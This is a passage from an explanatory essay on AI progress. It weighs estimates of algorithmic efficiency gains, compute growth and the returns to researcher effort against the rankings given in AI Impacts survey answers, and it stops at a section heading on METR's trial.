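L = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

This law for a model's error, L, adds three terms. The number of years since the start of the data is t, and g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective size of the model, N, and the effective amount of training data, D. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so effective compute per operation grows at the rate g + h.

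Researchers can fit a law to every model in the dataset, whatever its score. But the accuracy of the answer depends on the formula they assume, which here has methods improving at a steady rate and all laboratories equally skilled at any given date.

### From six domains to language models

Katja Grace, who later led AI Impacts' surveys, made an early comparison of algorithms and hardware in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). The domains were satisfiability problems (a kind of logic puzzle), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. The data were noisy, and most of the six fields had little to do with modern AI.

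In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown tracked how much compute it took to match the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, would have cut costs only 11-fold over the same seven years.

Erdil and Besiroglu found in a 2022 study of image classification that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. This is faster than Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months, but the interval includes that estimate, so the two results do not conflict.

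Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Using Shapley values, they credited 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger training runs and 5% to 40% to algorithms, depending on which models they compared. The 40% matches the share that Erdil and Besiroglu credited to algorithms in vision.

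Measured in effective compute, the algorithms' share is near the top of that range. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the same study as finding a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, and a gain of 7 orders of magnitude from physical compute. Algorithms therefore supplied 38% of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

These studies compared algorithms with different measures of computing progress. Grace compared them with hardware, as did Hernandez and Brown, and in both cases algorithms contributed about as much or more. Ho and colleagues compared them with all growth in compute, including growth from larger budgets, and found that compute contributed more.

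### One scale for many benchmarks

Few benchmarks stay useful for more than a year or two, because models soon score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by combining 1,324 scores that 179 models achieved on 38 benchmarks. It fits the equation

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b a measure of how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models that never took the same test can then share a scale, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

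The next step relates capability to training compute, F:

C_m = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. The study estimated k from three families of Meta models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). Within each family, Meta used one training recipe at several sizes, so the differences in capability come from compute. Fitting k across all models would have mixed the effects of compute and algorithms, because the two improved together.

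The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing the yearly rise in b by k gives the yearly growth in the logarithm of efficiency. Compute requirements therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, twice as fast as in the 2024 study.

The result depends heavily on which model family is used. LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, and LLaMA 3.1 gives a 20-fold one. The study treats the LLaMA 3.1 figure as suspect but reports no strong reason to exclude it. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold gain a year. Tracking the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives a ninefold gain.

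By the same numbers, the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and better algorithms and data would have produced about 0.30 of that, or a little over half, with compute held fixed. But the range for the 0.30 estimate runs from 0.1 to 0.5, so algorithms and data could have supplied anywhere from 18% to 91% of the gain. That range is consistent with almost any opinion a survey respondent might hold.

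### Testing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues used a more direct method and tested individual components. If the field really had become 22,000 times as efficient, they should have found the improvements responsible.

In small-scale experiments, all the algorithmic improvements tested together reduced compute only 7.9-fold. Adding other papers' estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the model on each piece of text, raises the total to about 76-fold. That is still almost 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold saving to be explained.

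Their explanation is that the most important improvements, such as the move from the LSTM to the transformer, save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. When they removed the refinements made since 2017 from a modern transformer, it scaled almost as well, so those refinements saved about the same share of compute at every size.

They also identified a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data, and its value grows with scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to use most of any additional compute for bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. The two methods need about the same compute for small models, but the older one wastes more as models grow.

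Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Improvement | Compute saving | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

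The total would still have to be 6.5 times as large to reach 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, better text splitting, many small untested innovations or an error in their extrapolation could explain the gap.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Ho notes that the LSTM runs stopped about five orders of magnitude below the scale of interest. Small errors in the slopes produce large errors in the extrapolated results over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in each direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. They also concede that nobody has worked out how best to scale LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than theirs.

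### What scale dependence does to the split

On a logarithmic scale, the credit for each input normally doesn't depend on the order in which the inputs changed, but it does if better algorithms save a larger share of compute at larger scales.

Suppose compute grows ten million-fold (7 orders of magnitude), while new algorithms cut the compute needed 20-fold at the starting scale and 3,360-fold at the final one. These reductions are close to what Gundlach and colleagues estimate for small runs and for 2023, respectively. Measured by the compute the old algorithms would have needed, total growth is 10.5 orders of magnitude.

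| Order of the changes | Credit to algorithms (orders of magnitude) | Credit to compute (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve, then compute grows | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Compute grows, then algorithms improve | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 2.4 | 8.1 |

Algorithms account for either 12% or about a third of the growth, depending on which input is counted first. The difference, 2.2 orders of magnitude, required both transformers and the chips to train large ones, so it can't be credited to either input alone.

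Hardware can contribute more than algorithms for people who train small models. At 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by only 20-fold, while Moore's law gives a 32-fold improvement in chips over the same period. An academic who trains small models and a company researcher who trains large ones could therefore disagree about which mattered more, and both be right about their own work.

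Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train mixture-of-experts transformers on ever more compute without changing the design. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by 63% each year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so algorithmic progress measured against ordinary transformers is zero.

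How badly this distorts an estimate depends on the length of the interval measured. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model on 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tests the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget, they might be 2.5 times as efficient, and the extra compute accounts for the difference.

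Davidson concludes that the distortion is small for companies that measure their progress every few months. Historical studies are more prone to it because they compare methods a decade apart, and compute grew a million-fold or more in that time.

### Estimates from 2026

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and co-author Han measured the effects of data and model design separately. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

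These gains overlapped. Multiplied together they come to 44-fold, but the 2025 recipe with the 2025 data was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe with the 2019 data, a gain of 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han give several reasons why this is well below Ho and colleagues' figure. Their models were too small to benefit from improvements that depend on scale, they used the same text-splitting method throughout, and a different choice of recipes or benchmarks would have changed the result.

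They also warn against dismissing work on model design. Many innovations stop large training runs from breaking down or let a run spread across more chips. This work makes more compute usable without reducing how much a run needs, so a measure of efficiency doesn't capture it.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that training compute for frontier models grew close to 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry added a factor of 7.5. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for 81% of the combined growth. However, the paper also finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. The gap between companies can therefore be larger than the entire shared gain, and much algorithmic progress may be private.

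Another result suggests that new methods did little for some abilities. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score that only the best models exceed at each level of compute in the main phase of training. On four of six benchmarks, estimates based on earlier models still fit later ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematics, later models kept exceeding the estimates. Algorithmic progress may therefore have been fast in mathematics and slow elsewhere, although a benchmark also can't show much progress when the best models are already close to the maximum score.

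Ho's own best guess has risen since 2024. He now estimates the yearly gain at about 10-fold, including work done after the main phase of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

### Objections and replies

Ho thinks the lack of good data is the main reason for the uncertainty. An estimate requires a model's training compute, its release date and a score comparable with those of other models, and companies often publish only the last two. Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* examines how quickly later models match an existing level of performance. Ho's table of estimates lists Scher's overall guess as 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

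In reply, Ho argues that very different approaches all find gains of several-fold a year, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. As a simple check, he compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took the same training compute but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The comparison implies an improvement of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

Parker Whitfill objected that Ho and colleagues' scaling law assumes all laboratories have equally good methods. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, fitting the law cannot separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. He calculated that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. Ho accepts the point, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But Whitfill's own estimate, made with two colleagues, was threefold a year, with a range from 2-fold to 40-fold. The family-by-family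 method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of the problem, but it relies on one company's models.

Concerns about benchmark choice are harder to answer. Developers can tune a model to do well on a well-known test without making it more useful, which would make estimates of progress too high. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates only slightly, because models carry some of their skills over to new tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its tests probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and suggests users give more weight to benchmarks they trust.

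That may not be enough. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar scale of model quality to track prices. When he dropped the benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But the distances between models changed enough to move the yearly change in his price index by 0.49 log points, compared with a headline figure of 0.73. Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on those distances too.

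Others object to the word "algorithmic". Analysts usually measure how much capability rose, subtract what compute explains and call the rest algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of this remainder comes from better data. Ho largely agrees and now prefers the term "software progress". He cites the move from raw web text to heavily filtered and artificial text, and the billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data.

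Patel and Han's result supports this view for small models. They suspect careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb poor text along with good. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Nobody has run the full experiment at the frontier. AI Impacts asked about datasets and algorithms separately, so testing respondents' answers depends on how much progress is credited to each.

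Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, raises a related problem. DistilBERT kept 97% of the original BERT model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Counting only that 3% makes distillation look like a 30-fold gain in efficiency, because it leaves out the compute used to train BERT. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models for this reason.

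Finally, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main phase of training, such as teaching a model to reason at length before answering. Companies publish too little about the compute involved for anyone to work out a trend. Ho and a colleague estimated that the first reasoning models improved as much on some tests as they would have with 10 times the training compute. Leaving out such improvements probably makes the estimates of progress too low, which is part of why Ho's guess is higher than the older estimates.

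### The price of a given score

Roodman and Bye reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about 13-fold a year. In one case, the price per question of scoring 75% on a hard science test fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

This figure measures what customers pay to run a finished model, so it reflects chips and competition as well as training methods. Developers can also train a small model for longer than is efficient, which costs more up front but makes every later answer cheaper. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level of performance, by 75-fold a year, compared with 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may be able to charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, the early fall in prices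 may not reflect better algorithms at all.

Price estimates also vary widely with the method. *The Price of Progress* cites an earlier study in which prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Zhu's index, which follows posted prices across the whole market and adjusts for quality, fell only about twofold a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models produce so much more text.

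Tadepalli compares these prices with training efficiency and finds that the improvement remaining after removing the effect of hardware is close to Ho and colleagues' rate. A respondent who treated the 13-fold fall as a fall in the cost of computing would therefore have also counted algorithmic progress, which was the subject of a different question.

### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets?

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, which implies that spending on the largest training runs has risen about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49).

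Measured on a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounted for 25% of the growth and larger budgets for 75%. If the growth were fourfold instead, cheaper computing's share would be 29%, and if it were sixfold, 22%.

Direct evidence on spending is broadly consistent with this. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found that the cost of training the largest models rose about 2.8-fold a year. With chips also getting cheaper, that implies training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, a little under the measured fivefold. The two figures cover different periods, and developers may also have got more out of each chip. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's total compute spending is growing threefold a year, a little slower than Anthropic's.

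According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, only half as fast as the computing power used in the largest training runs.

Adding algorithms splits the growth in effective compute into three parts. The table shows this split for five of the estimates above, using an assumed fivefold annual growth in training compute for all of them, although the studies cover different periods.

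| Basis of the estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain | Cheaper computing | Larger budgets | Algorithms and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public recipes and datasets in small models | 1.6-fold | 19% | 59% | 22% |
| Individual innovations, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 17% | 51% | 32% |
| Scaling law with a time term | 2.7-fold | 15% | 47% | 38% |
| Many benchmarks on one scale | 6-fold | 12% | 36% | 53% |
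| Ho's overall guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 10% | 31% | 59% |

Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding. Whether algorithms or larger budgets contributed more depends on which estimate is right, but cheaper computing contributed least in every row.

Some of the credit given to compute could go to larger datasets instead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training datasets at 2.5-fold a year. A model's training compute is proportional to its size multiplied by its data, so larger datasets account for more than half of a fivefold yearly rise in compute. This growth required both collecting the text and buying the chips to process it, so it could be credited to either data or compute.

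### Do the measurements support the survey's ranking?

AI Impacts asked how sensitive progress was to each input, not what share each contributed, so cheaper computing's low share does not by itself prove respondents wrong. In the earlier ten-year example, computing ranks above algorithms only if algorithmic efficiency rises less than 16-fold.

The measurements put the rise well above that threshold. Over ten years, Patel and Han's rate gives a 91-fold rise, and Hernandez and Brown's gives about 180-fold. Gundlach and colleagues reach 3,360-fold for 2012 to 2023, and Ho and colleagues reach 22,000-fold. Even the 20-fold gain at small scale is just over the threshold.

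Computing's contribution is slightly larger if algorithmic gains depend on scale. If prices fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold and budgets stay the same, the field ends up with a quarter of the compute, which puts it about one year behind at the historical growth rate of 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a year of scaling also makes new algorithms 63% more efficient relative to LSTMs, so the field loses a factor of about 6.5 in effective compute instead of 4. This raises the threshold for algorithms from 16-fold to about 42-fold, which all four estimates for the full period still exceed.

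Respondents could still defend the ranking if they imagined losing only the lesser discoveries. If the field had kept the transformer and the better balance of model size and data, but had none of the improvements that don't depend on scale, it would have lost only a factor of 2.6. Without the transformer, it would have lost a factor of up to 352, unless another team had found it or something equally good.

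A simpler explanation is that many respondents were thinking of total compute. Cheaper computing and larger budgets together account for 41% to 78% of the growth in the table, and for more than algorithms do in three of the five estimates. Those respondents might then have given too little credit to funding. Its median in 2022 was 25 points below that of computing, even though larger budgets added about three times as much to the growth of training compute as cheaper chips did.

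## How much does researcher effort matter when measured?

The measurements support the ranking by AI Impacts' respondents, who put researcher effort below the falling cost of computing. Most central estimates for AI imply that doubling the research effort on software eventually makes it about two to four times as efficient. On those estimates, a field with half as many researchers but the same compute would have ended a decade with perhaps 10% to 48% less effective compute. These figures are based on rough counts of staff and papers, and nobody has cleanly separated the effect of researchers from the effect of the compute they used.

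### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation that relates the speed of progress to the effort behind it. Most work on AI uses the version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The equation has the same form as GATE's law for software. A is the efficiency of the algorithms, I is research input, and β takes the place of φ. As before, a λ below 1 means that researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and a β above 0 means that ideas get harder to find.

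The ratio λ/β, written r, measures the returns to research effort. When research input and efficiency both grow steadily, efficiency grows r times as fast as input. Doubling the input eventually doubles efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

In newer versions, research input combines labour, L, with the compute used for experiments, K:

I = K^ε × L^(1−ε)

If ε is 0.67, doubling the compute raises research input by 59%, while doubling the staff raises it by 26%.

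### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. In every case, effort had risen substantially while progress per researcher had fallen sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. So the falling cost of computing took a great deal of research by chip engineers, but AI Impacts' question about researcher effort covered only AI research.

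For the productivity of the whole US economy, they estimated r at about 0.32, which means that doubling research effort raises productivity by about 25%. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied other statistical methods to the same data and got a similar r of 0.25. But they found only weak evidence that research effort affects productivity at all, because a model in which effort has no effect fits the data almost as well (p = 0.13).

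The number of researchers and productivity both rose steadily from 1948 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974. Because they rose so closely together, the 67 years of data provide only about as much information for estimating λ and β separately as three independent observations would. It is reasonable to believe that more researchers caused the growth, but support for that belief has to come from outside these data.

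### Estimates for software

For four fields of software, Erdil and colleagues then compared the number of people who had published papers on the subject with how fast the software had become more efficient. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did the same for language models but counted papers instead of people. They also made an estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute.

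| Field | Measure of research input | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests run per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
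| Frontier AI | Staff and compute at OpenAI | 0.96 | Not given |
| Frontier AI | Staff at leading laboratories | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The last row is Tadepalli's own estimate. The ranges for chess and for his estimate are 95% intervals, and the others are 90% intervals.

Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of the Stockfish chess program's efficiency between 2013 and 2024. It is also the only case where Erdil and colleagues found statistically significant evidence that research input matters (p = 0.004). But they measured input by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran on a shared network of computers. That is closer to experimental compute than to researcher effort, so the result provides little evidence about how much researcher effort matters.

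The other four estimates by Erdil and colleagues each rest on a single average rate of improvement, so the results depend heavily on prior assumptions. The rate for SAT solvers is itself a rough inference. Erdil and colleagues combined Moore's law with a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and got a doubling every two years.

A common shortcut for estimating r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For chess, this gives 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full data. Both frontier AI estimates in the table use the shortcut, because nobody outside the companies has a detailed record of how their algorithms improved.

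Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI since late 2022 uses growth rates in natural logarithms: 1.1 a year for algorithmic efficiency (threefold), 1.3 for compute (3.7-fold) and 0.85 for staff (2.3-fold). They set ε at 0.67 because they guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending, and in a competitive market an input's share of spending should match its exponent. The result is

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

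By this accounting, compute supplied about three-quarters of the growth in research input and staff about a quarter. Tadepalli got 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone, which credits researchers with everything that extra experiments contributed. Adding compute, using Ho and Whitfill's weights, would lower his estimate to 0.80.

### Why effort is the hardest input to measure

Analysts can estimate compute from chip purchases or from the size of a model and its dataset. Researcher effort has no comparable unit, and even headcount figures differ. Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's staff growth at 2.3-fold a year, while a later paper by Whitfill and two other colleagues cites 1.6-fold. The two figures may cover different periods, but using the slower rate raises r from 0.96 to about 1.07. Company headcounts also often include sales and operations staff.

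It is also unclear whose effort to count. Language models use residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision, and companies build on academic research that does not appear in their accounts. Ho and Whitfill think academia has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so leaving it out makes research input appear to grow too fast and makes the estimate of r too low. The omission matters here because AI Impacts asked about the whole field. If the field's combined research input grew by 50% a year, for example, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would imply an r of 2.7.

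Headcounts also treat researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible. Researchers differ partly in their judgement about which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems against human experts on this skill, treats it as a way to get more progress from each unit of experimental compute.

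How much researchers duplicate each other's work is no easier to estimate. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' 90% range for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0. Halving the number of researchers would at first slow progress by 18% at the bottom of that range and stop it almost entirely at the top.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. People and money move into fields that look promising, so rapid progress can attract researchers as well as result from their work. To separate the two effects, Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside event that changed research effort without otherwise affecting progress, but they did not find a suitable one.

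Finally, the number of researchers grew at the same time as compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that existing estimates of r come from years of rapid growth in compute, so they may attribute gains to research when only larger training runs made them possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between staff, data and compute. Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

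### Can compute replace researchers?

A laboratory short of chips can make up for it by designing experiments carefully, and one short of staff could run more experiments and think less about each. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, a company will use about 20% more compute per researcher. If σ is 0, it needs the two in a fixed ratio whatever they cost. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

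The table shows how research input changes in a laboratory where staff and compute start out equally important and the amount of compute stays fixed.

| σ | Half the staff | 100 times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of the original | No change |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 70% | 6 times |
| 1 | 71% | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 73% | 35 times |
| Unlimited | 75% | About 50 times |

Forecasts in which AI systems supply a huge amount of research labour depend heavily on σ. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates that with a σ of about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. σ matters far less for AI Impacts' question, because halving the staff leaves between 50% and 75% of research input in every row. People who disagree completely about an intelligence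 explosion could therefore still give similar answers about the past decade.

The exception is a laboratory that starts out unbalanced. If σ is 0 and chips are already the bottleneck, losing half the staff might not slow progress at all.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how compute per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their main model gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. A second model gave −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that compute and labour cannot replace each other at all.

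The main model counts operations as an input, while the other counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Those experiments kept getting bigger.

Suppose wages double, the price of an operation falls by 90%, and a useful experiment comes to need 100 times as many operations. Relative to wages, an operation is now 20 times cheaper, but an experiment is five times as expensive. Suppose the company also spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If we measure compute in operations, the company has shifted its spending toward the input that became cheaper, so compute and researchers look like substitutes. They look like complements if we measure compute in experiments, because the company has then spent more on the input that became more expensive, presumably because it could not manage without it.

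The data are too limited to show which model is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The true fraction would not matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed, the second model could be badly wrong, because the assumption keeps the number of possible frontier experiments fixed. The main result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ dropped to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes.

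The better choice probably depends on the research. Researchers who want a faster way to do the same calculation can test one without training a large model, but those who want a method that works at the frontier may have to run experiments at that scale.

### How much compute did past innovations need?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute used for the experiments in each of the papers behind 36 innovations used in the main training phase of DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. The transformer paper's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at full speed could do that in about 11 hours.

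A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computing operations to develop, because they were more efficient ways of doing mathematically identical calculations. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. For example, developing a method for spreading training across many chips requires many chips, even without a full training run.

Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s. He concluded that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

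This seems to favour researchers over compute, but Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers. He left out failed attempts, earlier work that a paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. He also had no access to leading companies' secret methods. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so some innovations could probably have been made with less.

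The number of operations required is also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant number, it grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical such innovation will need 10²⁴ operations by 2028, about 25,000 times as many as the original transformer experiments used.

Counting innovations also gives a minor refinement the same weight as the transformer. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and validate. The transformer is only partly an exception. A researcher could have invented it with only eight chips, but the field needed far larger training runs to learn how much its advantage grows with scale.

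### What would slower compute growth do?

If the most valuable methods depend on scale, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues expect this to happen if energy, chip supplies or regulation limit compute growth.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the human working time needed for software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, algorithms improve only through experimental compute, and the horizon depends on both algorithms and training compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Under OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, AI would manage month-long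 tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that researchers are not the bottleneck, so their result is not evidence that researchers are unimportant. They did check that the horizon rises steadily with training compute within two families of AI models, but it would also do so if researchers produced all the algorithmic progress.

In an appendix, they add staff to the model. Halving the growth of compute then slows progress by about 45% instead of 50%. But they give staff the exponent of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill estimated for compute. If the two exponents are swapped back and compute grows fivefold a year, the slowdown is about 47%. On the same assumptions, halving the growth of staff while compute grows as usual would slow progress by only 3%.

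### An answer to the survey's question

AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine that there had been half as many researchers, but it did not say what would have happened to the compute for experiments. The remaining researchers might have had all of it, giving each twice as much, or the compute might have shrunk with the staff, leaving the same amount per researcher.

The table covers both cases for three values of r, from the bottom of Tadepalli's range to the top of Ho and Whitfill's range for language models. The figures assume that researchers do not duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), that labour's exponent is one-third, and that algorithms and total effective compute would otherwise have grown as in the earlier ten-year example.

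| r | Same total compute: loss in effective compute | Same total compute: loss in its logarithm | Same compute per researcher: loss in effective compute | Same compute per researcher: loss in its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 10% | 1% | 27% | 2% |
| 1 | 21% | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| 3.2 | 48% | 4% | 85% | 11% |

The survey medians of 30% in 2016 and 25% in 2022 are both reasonable if respondents measured progress by effective compute and left total compute unchanged. If they thought in orders of magnitude, both medians are more than twice as high as any figure in the table.

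The logarithmic losses are small because halving a fast-growing input only delays it. With staff growing 2.3-fold a year, the delay is ten months. If compute had also been delayed by ten months, algorithms would be roughly ten months behind too. In a field whose staff grew by 50% a year, the delay would be 20 months.

Respondents may instead have pictured the immediate slowdown. With total compute unchanged and λ at 1, losing half the researchers would at first slow algorithmic progress by 21%, close to the 2022 median. The slowdown would then shrink, because a field that had progressed more slowly would have more easy ideas left to find.

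These estimates also support ranking computing above researcher effort. In the ten-year example, the smaller fall in prices reduced effective compute by 75% through smaller training runs alone. Halving the number of researchers would reduce it as much only if r were above 2 and experimental compute shrank with the staff. More expensive computing would also have meant fewer experiments, which at an r of 1 could have made algorithms up to 2.5 times less efficient by the end of the decade, for a total loss of about 90%. With this effect included, computing ranks above researcher effort at every value of r in the table.

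## How well do technical people judge causes in their own work?

The answers that AI Impacts collected can't be checked directly, because nobody can rerun a decade of AI research with half the researchers. The nearest test is whether technical people can tell how much one input, help from AI, speeds up their own work. In the most careful experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. Specialists who predicted the result were even further off, and averaging their predictions did not help. Self-flattery, the obvious explanation for such mistakes, fits the AI Impacts surveys poorly, because researchers there gave researcher effort some of the lowest ratings.

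### METR's trial

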